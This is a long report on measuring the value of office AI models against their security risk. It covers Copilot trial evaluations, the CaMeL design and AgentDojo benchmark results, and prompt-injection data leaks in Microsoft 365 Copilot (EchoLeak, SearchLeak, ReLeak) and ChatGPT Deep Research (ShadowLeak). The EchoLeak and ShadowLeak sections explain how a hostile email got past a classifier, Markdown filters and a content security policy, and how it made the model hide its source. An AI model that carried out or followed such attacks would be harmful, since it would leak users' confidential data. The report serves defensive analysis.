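Including a comparison group is a clear improvement on the 2025 evaluations, but this one has problems. The department gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, took no measurements beforehand and relied on what staff reported. Before any adjustment, the estimated saving was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, job and similar factors barely changed it, but also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes. The department suggests that enthusiasts may spend longer on some tasks anyway, which would hide part of Copilot's benefit.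 However, it asked people about their earlier interest after they had used Copilot, which it accepts may have influenced their answers, so the evidence is too weak to justify nearly doubling the estimate.

It is also unclear whether the 19 minutes is a daily total or an average per task. The results for eight tasks range from 9 minutes for transcribing or summarising meetings to 26 for finding information. They average 19 and add up to 155, so the 19 minutes appears to be an average per task. A daily total of 155 minutes would be hard to believe, since only 30% of users said they saved over an hour a day.

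For an agency thinking about claimants' letters, the choice of participants matters more than any of this. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to head-office staff and excluded frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so we can learn little about casework from its results.

Meanwhile, the government has bought many more licences. Nine of the 12 bodies in the first trial kept their licences, according to Microsoft's *What happens when you give 20,000 people Copilot*. In June 2026, NHS England began giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a 30,000-person trial reported savings of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*).

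The National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog, has become more insistent about evidence. In May 2026 it published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI*. Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* reports that the NAO warned that productivity gains from AI may not become savings for the whole organisation. The NAO's head, Gareth Davies, has also pressed departments to be open about costs, according to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026).

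Evaluations also come out long after the trials they cover. The Department for Work and Pensions' evaluation covers a trial that ended in March 2025. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), which evaluates an in-house language model tool, also covers a trial that ended that month, but was published in September 2026. Models have improved a great deal since these trials, so the error rates found in them are probably higher than those of current models. An organisation that wants to know what its present tool is worth will have to measure that itself.

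### What makes the value of a workflow checkable

A model's effect is much easier to measure when it does one fixed task. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Decision-makers with the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. The group with the tool spent 23 minutes less on average reviewing each transcript, a reduction of 32%. Specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The department also sampled the final decisions and found similar quality in both groups.

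This was a small pilot and staff still logged their own times. Even so, it says more about whether the tool is worth using than the Copilot surveys do, because it comes close to meeting four conditions:

- The task is bounded. One kind of document goes in and one kind of summary comes out, so last month's results are a reasonable guide to next month's.
- There is a baseline, either from measuring the same work beforehand or from a comparable team that works without the model.
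- People can check the output in less time than the model saves. Otherwise they might as well do the task themselves.
- Someone has measured the error rate by comparing outputs with the source material, because users don't notice every error. In the Department for Business and Trade pilot, 43% of diary keepers said they had never come across false information from Copilot, and it is impossible to tell how many of them had simply missed it.

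The third condition is the hardest to meet, and the asylum pilot may not have met it. The 23-minute saving appears to count only decision-makers' time, not that of the specialists who checked the summaries. If a specialist needed half an hour per transcript, the Home Office lost time overall. The summaries also had no references to the transcript, and some users said this limited how much time they saved.

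References would help a reader confirm what a summary contains, but reliably finding omissions would still require reading the whole transcript, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A practical compromise is to check every summary quickly and a random sample in full. If the benefits agency compared 450 summaries with the original letters and found errors in 5%, the true error rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%.

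A task that is easy to measure can still be dangerous. Leaving a fact out of an asylum summary could contribute to someone being sent back to persecution, so this workflow would be a poor fit for the six agencies' low-risk rule even if its error rate were very low.

A fixed task also needs less access. A tool that summarises transcripts needs only the transcript, not a mailbox or a web connection. Copilot, by contrast, has its user's permissions and can retrieve any document the user can open. The Government Digital Service warns that this may reveal files that staff should never have been able to see. Strangers can also email those staff, so the assistant may read hostile text alongside private data. The EchoLeak vulnerability showed that an attacker could exploit this combination.

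An organisation that uses a general assistant accepts all of this exposure, even for uses that aren't worthwhile. According to the diaries, users lost time on average when they used the assistant for scheduling and image generation, and saved the most time when drafting documents. Much drafting needs only the document being written and a few chosen sources, so a department could keep much of the benefit while letting the model read far less.

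### The break-even point

Once an organisation has measured a workflow's value, it can compare that value with the cost of a breach. Suppose one team at the benefits agency handles 2,000 letters a month, and a model that summarises them saves six minutes on each. A caseworker takes two minutes to check each summary. The model makes an error in 5% of the summaries, and each error takes 20 minutes to fix.

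| Item | Calculation | Minutes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 2,000 letters × 6 minutes | 12,000 |
| Checking | 2,000 letters × 2 minutes | −4,000 |
| Correcting errors | 100 letters × 20 minutes | −2,000 |
| Net saving | | 6,000 |

The team gains 100 hours, worth £3,000 if an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30. If a breach would cost the agency £500,000, the workflow breaks even when the monthly chance of a breach is 0.6% (£3,000 divided by £500,000), or about one breach every 14 years. If narrower access and egress filtering cut the loss to £50,000, the workflow breaks even at 6%, or one breach every 17 months.

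The result depends heavily on the quantities that the Copilot trials measured badly. If caseworkers overestimate the saving and it is actually four minutes a letter, the net gain falls by two thirds, to £1,000, and the break-even chance without the safeguards falls to 0.2%. If checking takes five minutes instead of two, or if the error rate reaches 20%, there is no net gain to offset any risk.

The table also slightly overstates the workflow's benefit, because it assumes that caseworkers catch every error and omits the price of the software. The business news site Verdict gave Copilot's UK list price as £277.20 per user a year, or £231 a month for a team of ten. Verdict also argued that none of the value estimated in the cross-government trial was a cashable saving. The same is true of the £3,000, unless the agency uses the 100 hours to clear a backlog or avoid hiring someone.

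A more serious weakness is that nobody knows the chance of a breach well. Tests of prompt injection measure how often an attack works once someone tries it, but they can't predict how many people will try it on this agency. The agency can't learn the chance quickly from experience either. With a monthly chance of 6%, it would still have a 48% chance of getting through its first year without a breach, and might conclude that it was safe. The loss is also uncertain, since an attacker could steal one file or a whole archive, and much of the harm would fall on claimants without appearing in the agency's accounts. So the calculation shows what the agency has to believe for the workflow to be worthwhile, but not whether that belief is true.

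The calculation can still help with a decision. Suppose the safeguards cost £1,000 a month to run, and the agency can't tell whether the monthly chance of a breach is 0.2% or 2%. At 0.2%, the workflow is worth £2,000 a month without the safeguards and £1,900 with them. At 2%, it loses £7,000 a month without them and still gains £1,000 with them. Paying for the safeguards would therefore leave the agency £100 a month worse off if the risk is low and £8,000 a month better off if it is high. This assumes the safeguards cut the loss from a breach to £50,000, which the agency can investigate by having its own testers attack the system and seeing how much data they can get out.

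## Fixing the steps before the model reads untrusted text: CaMeL

The safeguards in the benefits agency's calculation paid for themselves by reducing what an attacker could take in a breach. One way to do this is to set an agent's steps before it reads anything a stranger wrote, so that a hostile letter cannot add a step. This is the idea behind CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

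CaMeL grew out of a proposal by Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to divide an assistant between two language models. One plans the work and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL as an exception to the "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until then.

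### Sending Bob's document

Suppose a member of the agency's policy team tells an assistant to "send the document Bob asked for in the meeting notes". The notes are in a shared file that everyone at the meeting can edit. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, set out CaMeL's steps using a similar request. First a planning model, which sees the request and a description of the tools but not the notes, writes a short program along these lines:

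```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It opens the notes and stores their text. The planning model never sees that text.
2. It passes the notes to the second model, the reader, which extracts the address and the title. The reader has no tools, so it can only hand back values.
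3. It labels every value with its sources and with the people who may see it. A value worked out from other values inherits their labels. The address therefore carries a label showing that it came from the notes, and the document carries a list of the staff who can open it.
4. Before each tool call it runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

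Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to replace Bob's address with an outside one. Any instructions the attacker added to search the mailbox or delete a file would have no effect, because the planning model had finished the program before anything opened the notes. But the program does send an email, and the reader will return the false address, so without a policy the interpreter would send the document to the attacker. The attacker could also choose which document to steal by changing the title in the notes.

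A policy on recipients stops this theft. For example, it might let the email tool send a document only to people who can already open it. The owner of the outside address can't open the document, so the interpreter refuses to send it. If the attacker changes only the title and leaves Bob's address alone, Bob may receive the wrong document, but only one he is already allowed to read.

The same policy can block the honest request, since Bob may have asked for the document because he can't open it. The agency could instead accept any recipient whose address comes from the staff directory. That works for a colleague but fails if Bob is a contractor whose address appears only in the notes. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it. The interpreter could show the user that the address came from the notes, which is more helpful than most approval requests.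 But the experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that some users would still approve the email.

### Simpler restrictions

A simpler design than CaMeL is sometimes enough. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure. The table lists the patterns roughly from most to least restrictive. The researchers don't rank all six, and the order of the middle rows is debatable.

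| Pattern | Restriction | Office task |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | A helpdesk assistant answers "I'm locked out" with a link to the password page. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and may return only a constrained answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code can then combine the answers. | Find which of today's letters report a change of address. |
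| Dual LLM | The planning model handles extracted values as sealed variables that it cannot open. | Copy the date of an appointment from an email into a calendar. |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any model reads the data. CaMeL works this way. | Send Bob the document he asked for. |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent commits to a list of tool calls, then reads the results and fills in the details. | Email today's schedule to a named manager. |
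| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query. | Answer a question about leave from the staff handbook. |

Map-reduce is attractive for the agency's letters because a hostile letter can affect only its own yes-or-no result. A claimant could get a letter sorted into the wrong pile but could not change how the system treats anyone else's. Plan-then-execute restricts an attacker less, because text planted in a calendar entry could rewrite the whole message to the manager. It could not change the recipient, since the plan already names one.

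Unlike the other patterns, context minimisation protects against hostile instructions in the user's question. An employee might paste in website text containing such instructions, which could shape the answer. The system removes them by deleting the question before the model writes its answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that the choice and order of an email and calendar assistant's actions should very rarely depend on what is in the messages. If so, fixing the steps in advance need not make the assistant much less useful. They also point out that a hostile email could still influence the wording of a reply and get sensitive information hidden in it, even when a model without tools writes the draft.

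### Fewer completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software. Its 97 harmless tasks cover email, calendars and files (40 tasks), Slack messaging (21), travel booking (20) and banking (16). It also has 35 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send money or leak a message. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same area gives 949 attacked runs. The benchmark records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met.

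In its published results, CaMeL with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 53.6% of the harmless tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote that figure alongside their own test of GPT-4o without defences, which completed 83.0%. They could not fully reproduce the CaMeL result, so the 29-point gap compares measurements by two different teams. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks in its test but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, though the adaptation may have caused some of those failures. The study's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

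CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors would reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models probably write programs that anticipate more of what could happen.

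Most of the remaining failures occurred because the planning model had to fix the steps too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can search again, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for it. Sometimes a component that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a similar case, and the program continued anyway. The planning model must also know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool's description.

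A fixed program should therefore suit the bounded tasks whose value is easiest to measure, such as summarising a letter, which takes the same steps every time. Investigating why a claimant's payments stopped may take different steps for each claimant, so the agency would lose more by fixing them in advance.

### What the policies add and cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched CaMeL's policies off, so their figures show only the downside of the fixed program. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the policies' effect by running AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policies on and off. They also tested their own agent, Randori.

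| System | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Harmless tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

With only 16 different tasks, the completion rates have margins of error of around 20 points or more in each direction, but CaMeL clearly completed far fewer tasks with the policies on. The fixed program alone stopped about 99% of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call. In the other 47, as with Bob's request, the program already contains a step the attacker can use, so an organisation needs policies for those cases.

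The policies block so much legitimate work because many tasks depend on untrusted data. Many of the banking tasks involve paying a bill or following instructions in a file, so the account number comes from an untrusted source, just as Bob's address does. Garby and colleagues cite another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. TypeGuard's designers argue that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". On that view, the system is less useful partly because it refuses to do dangerous things.

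Randori recovers many of these tasks by letting the planning model approve particular untrusted values in advance. If the user asks it to pay a bill, the program can mark the account number on the bill as acceptable for that payment. The agent also tests each program on invented data and fixes it before running it on real data. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The interpreter had tracked where the account number came from, but that could not show whether the bill was genuine.

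The attack figures deserve some scepticism because AgentDojo has become too easy. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for teams of agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, while Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues matched CaMeL's perfect score with a model that simply rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions, and their agent still completed 74% of the harmless tasks. Some attacks that adapted to this defence did get through.

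So on this benchmark a strong model gains almost nothing from CaMeL. The reason to use it is that its protection, like an outbound filter's, doesn't depend on recognising an attack. An attacker can't add a line to the program by rewording the meeting notes, because the program is written before a model reads them.

### The cost in computing

CaMeL also uses more tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say that for the median AgentDojo task, it needs 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, though the medians they list give ratios of about 1.8 and 2.2. The averages are higher, about 3.6 and 6.1, because some tasks use far more tokens than the rest. For most offices, the extra tokens are probably a smaller problem than the unfinished tasks, which staff have to complete by hand.

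Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to fit into this design, because the planning model must anticipate every window and pop-up without seeing any of them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a fallback for each situation it could foresee. The average program was 213 lines long, compared with 52 on AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the restriction, the restricted agent completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

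The restricted agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the ordinary one. By contrast, *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style agent used about a fifth as many tokens as an undefended agent. Planning once avoids a lot of repeated reading, but this comparison counts only successful runs, and the CaMeL-style agent may have succeeded mainly on short tasks.

### Untrusted text in the request

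CaMeL's central guarantee is known in computer security as control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define it for agents as keeping to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data can determine which of the planned branches the program takes, but it cannot add new ones.

The guarantee depends on the request being trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this dependence as one of three gaps in the design, along with manipulated output and side channels. If a caseworker pastes part of a claimant's email into a request, the planning model reads the claimant's words as instructions. Staff could easily do this without realising it matters.

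Software can make the same mistake. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies turned off, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database where the researchers had planted a malicious instruction. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and included the summary in its instruction to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated everything it received as a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the summary to the colleague but also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

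The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. Their interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output, and it keeps the labels attached to data that moves between agents. In their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the fix. The fix lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

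Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. If a program skips a branch that would have changed a variable, CaMeL leaves the variable's label as it was, even though the unchanged value may reveal something about private data. CaMeL also reruns programs that fail. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each rerun may reveal one more yes-or-no fact about it. Both are side channels, which reveal information indirectly. A planning model is unlikely to create a serious leak like these by accident, so the gaps matter most when an attacker can influence the request.

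### False information inside a correct program

CaMeL doesn't check whether what the reader returns is true, so a misleading letter can still produce a wrong summary. The label will show that the summary came from the letter, which may help a caseworker who decides to check it.

False information can also make a program take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues showed this with an agent whose programs included a step for dismissing cookie notices. An advertisement designed to look like a cookie notice drew the agent to another website. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to verify each click, but attacks got past both checks.

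CaMeL's guarantee can become almost meaningless if the program has enough branches. Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file. With the policies off, the planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The file's author could then choose any of those tools without making the program depart from its plan.

### Someone has to write the policies

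An organisation must therefore write policies for tools that can do harm, and *SPA* (2026) points out that the system's security depends on every policy being correct and complete. At the benefits agency, someone would have to decide who may receive a medical report, whether a claimant's solicitor counts, and what happens when a claimant changes solicitors. If the email policy covers attachments but not the message body, an attacker can have the data sent in the body.

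FIDES, another system that tracks the origin of data, gives everything the planning model has seen one combined label for secrecy and trustworthiness. This is simpler and requires fewer detailed rules, but it can't express distinctions such as which solicitor may see which report. FIDES also consults the planning model again at every step. In the screen tests by Foerster and colleagues, this took 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

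A policy that looks at one tool call at a time also can't easily express a rule about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT, an extension to CaMeL, for such rules. In one of their examples, an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. The agency might similarly require a caseworker's approval before any program stops a payment. CaMeLoT maps every route the program could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes that route to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. This happens before the program calls any tool, so a bad plan fails without leaving a job half-finished. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

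## Data leaving through a trusted domain: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

CaMeL checks each tool call before it runs, but data can also leave when a browser displays a model's answer. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let data out this way. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. An attacker only had to email someone who used Copilot. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

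Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, then adding whatever looks relevant to the model's context (the text the model receives). Only employees can use Copilot, but an email from outside could end up in the same context as confidential files.

Suppose a manager at the benefits agency received a hostile email last week and today asks Copilot about parental leave. Copilot retrieves the email along with some internal documents, and the model follows the email's instructions. A question on another subject could also have triggered the attack. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account, says the researchers wrote the email to match questions on many workplace subjects.

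The attacker could take anything in the context, including the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had fetched. The manager can open more than that, but an attacker could try to get more by sending more emails and waiting for the manager to ask more questions.

### How each safeguard failed

The first safeguard was a classifier that screened text for injected instructions before the model read it. The researchers bypassed it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ordinary business emails also ask people to find information and pass it on, so a classifier that blocked every such request would block many legitimate emails. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real attacks to train these classifiers on.

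The second safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, because a link's address can carry data to whoever runs the website. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to produce headings, links and images. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the filter missed some of them. An attacker could therefore get a working link into the answer, but the manager would still have had to click it.

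Browsers load images automatically, so if the attack used an image instead of a link, the user didn't have to click anything. The filter had the same gap for images as for links, so the browser sent a request containing the stolen data as soon as it displayed the answer.

A third safeguard, the content security policy, would have stopped the browser from sending that request directly to the attacker. A website sends this policy to the browser along with a page. It lists the sources from which the page may load images, scripts and other material, and the browser blocks all others. Copilot's policy allowed images from 29 sources, apparently all connected with Microsoft's own products.

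One of those sources was Teams, which had a preview service that fetched the content at any web address a browser sent it. The browser could therefore send a permitted request to Teams, and a Teams server would pass the data on to the attacker. The researchers had already found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

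Copilot usually names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the manager. The researchers' email included an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot complied. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, says the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

The link filter and the content security policy were both deterministic safeguards, the kind the NCSC recommends relying on, but a deterministic rule gives a guarantee only about what it checks. The link filter's list of formats was incomplete, and the browser applied the policy correctly but had no control over what Teams did next. Neither safeguard failed because a model misjudged something.

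### Two severity scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, both agree that the attack is easy, needs no action by the victim and no account, and seriously compromises confidentiality.

Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data. The US database's score reflects neither judgment. Under the standard scoring formula, the first judgment alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the second accounts for the rest of the difference. Microsoft's first judgment seems to fit the attack better, since a flaw in Copilot exposed files and messages that other services held.

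Neither score measures how often attackers used the flaw. Three days after the disclosure, CISA recorded no known exploitation, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Any stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft server, so the company may have been able to check its own logs.

### Shared context and a permitted relay

EchoLeak depended on two weaknesses. One was exposure, because Copilot processed outside email and confidential files in the same context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source cause a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of the confused deputy problem. Under the NCSC's rule, Copilot would have lost access to the agency's internal files while processing a stranger's email.

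Reddy and Gujral suggest a more convenient version of that rule, in which Copilot would answer from internal sources by default, use outside email only when the user asked for it, and never combine the two in one answer. They argue that this separation would stop EchoLeak, although a table in the same paper rates it as ineffective against the zero-click leak. The argument is more convincing than the table, because the hostile instructions would no longer share a context with data worth stealing. The researchers ran no experiments, so their ratings are predictions.

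The other weakness was in egress. If a permitted domain will fetch any address that someone gives it, permitting that domain effectively permits every site it can reach. Whoever reviews an allowlist therefore has to find out what each service on it does with the requests it receives. It isn't enough to know that a reputable company runs it. (An attacker may also have an account on a permitted service, and then no relay is necessary.)

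An organisation that finds a relay on its allowlist can remove the whole domain, but this may break features that people use. It can instead allow only the specific addresses that supply images. Copilot's policy was much broader, with 11 of its 29 entries covering every subdomain of a domain. The relay's operator can also restrict where the relay sends requests. Reddy and Gujral recommend an image proxy that fetches only addresses carrying a valid digital signature from the application. This would block addresses that the model made up, unless the application automatically signed them.

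### Microsoft's fix and what it cost

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers didn't need to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before the model reads it. They also say Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts.

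Microsoft (2025) explained its general approach to indirect prompt injection in July, without mentioning EchoLeak. It uses some defences that only reduce the chance of a successful attack. These include classifiers and a technique called Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text to help the model distinguish it from the user's instructions. Because some attacks will get past these defences, Microsoft also tries to ensure that a successful injection does no harm:

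- Customers can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them.
- Ordinary code blocks known ways of getting data out, including images and some untrusted links.
- For some actions, the user has to give consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send it.

This approach is sensible, and parts of it were in place before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an email to put private data into a clickable link, a flaw Microsoft fixed in July 2024. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that Microsoft used a content security policy to stop image leaks from Bing Chat in May 2023. So Microsoft already knew that data could leak through links and images, but its defences against both had gaps.

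Closing these routes makes Copilot less useful. Microsoft accepts that asking for consent worsens the user experience. Reddy and Gujral point out that a Copilot that ignores outside messages may miss relevant information, though they don't measure how much.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a rule that administrators can use to stop Copilot from drawing on external email. It compares the rule with a mail filter meant to catch injections before they reach the mailbox. The rule has the advantage of covering messages that have already arrived, but how much it disrupts work depends heavily on who uses Copilot. The agency's policy team might lose very little, because most of its work is internal, but the caseworkers would lose what they wanted Copilot for, since claimants' emails all come from outside.

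### More leaks from Copilot

Microsoft says it looks for variants when someone reports a flaw, but it missed at least one. *SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began when a user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot disabled images in an answer only after it had finished writing, and by then the browser had already tried to load them. The content security policy permitted Bing, and Bing's image search fetched pictures from any address it received, so Bing could relay data just as Teams had.

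Bing was already on the list of permitted sources that Aim Labs published in 2025, so checking that list for services that fetch outside addresses could have revealed this relay a year earlier. Microsoft has since fixed SearchLeak, and Varonis now recommends that security teams do this kind of check.

On 3 December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), data could leave through an image's address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, but it failed. Microsoft patched all three flaws between September and November, and the researchers know of no real attacks.

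In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the researchers' view that "too little progress has been made". Their company sells security products and so benefits from that conclusion, but three new leaks in the same product are good evidence for it.

### ShadowLeak: requests from the vendor's cloud

In EchoLeak, the first request came from the user's browser, so it crossed the customer's network, where the customer's own filter had a small chance of stopping it. The chance was small because an organisation that uses Teams has to allow traffic to Teams. In ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware found in 2025, the customer's filter had no chance of stopping the leak.

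The flaw was in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. It can also search a user's Gmail if the user connects it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which a hostile email led the agent to find an employee's name and address in another message. The agent then opened a web page on the researchers' server, with those details encoded in the URL. OpenAI's safeguards blocked early attempts, but the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The researchers saw no restriction on which websites the agent could open.

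The agent's browsing tool ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request went directly from OpenAI to the attacker. The customer's web gateway, browser settings and monitoring software could not block or record it. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* advisory (2025), even a strict list of permitted addresses on the customer's network would not have helped.

Only OpenAI could filter this traffic. It fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. It also stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had been given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that an agent could still reveal information despite this restriction, through its choice of which ready-made addresses to open. OpenAI fixed that flaw in December.

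OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter check. OpenAI checks whether the link's exact address appears in an index of public web pages, which a crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI applies the check to Deep Research's searches as well as the pages it opens. The company decided against relying on a list of trusted websites, partly because a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one.

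Checking the full address against a public index is a better test than the domain check in Copilot's content security policy. A request to Teams with newly stolen data in its address would have passed the domain check, but the full address would almost certainly not have been in a public index. Embrace The Red calls the index check a significant improvement but notes that an agent can still leak small amounts of data through its choice of public addresses, and suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. It also warns that the check protects only the products whose developers remember to use it.

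### Where a filter has to sit

A filter can block only the requests that pass through it, so an organisation has to find out where each request starts. Messaging apps are easy to overlook. PromptArmor notes that apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch link previews, which sends the same type of request as a click. An agent that replies through one of these apps can therefore leak data as soon as its message appears.

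| Where the request starts | How data can leave | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's browser | The browser loads an image in the answer. | The vendor, with a content security policy, or the customer, with a network filter. |
| A messaging app | The app fetches a preview of a link. | The app's maker, or an administrator if the app lets them turn previews off. |
| A relay on a permitted domain | A server fetches an address that it received in a request. | Whoever runs the relay. |
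| An agent in the vendor's cloud | The agent's browsing tool opens a web page. | The vendor, or the customer if the vendor provides a setting for it. |
| An agent on the customer's own servers | A tool or program makes a web request. | The customer, with a network filter. |

The benefits agency can control the last of these directly and has some control over the first. For the others, it depends mostly on other companies. Before it connects a cloud agent to its mailboxes, it should ask the vendor which servers make requests, which destinations they can reach, and whether the agency can restrict those destinations and see the logs. If the vendor can't answer, the agency can still limit exposure, for example by connecting the agent only to its public leaflets.

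## Measuring network filters against prompt defences: the Silent Egress experiment

If the benefits agency runs an agent on its own servers, it can filter the agent's traffic itself. A simpler option is to instruct the model to distrust whatever it reads. In *Silent Egress*, published in February 2026, Lan, Kaul and two colleagues, all at eBay, compared the two approaches on the same agent.

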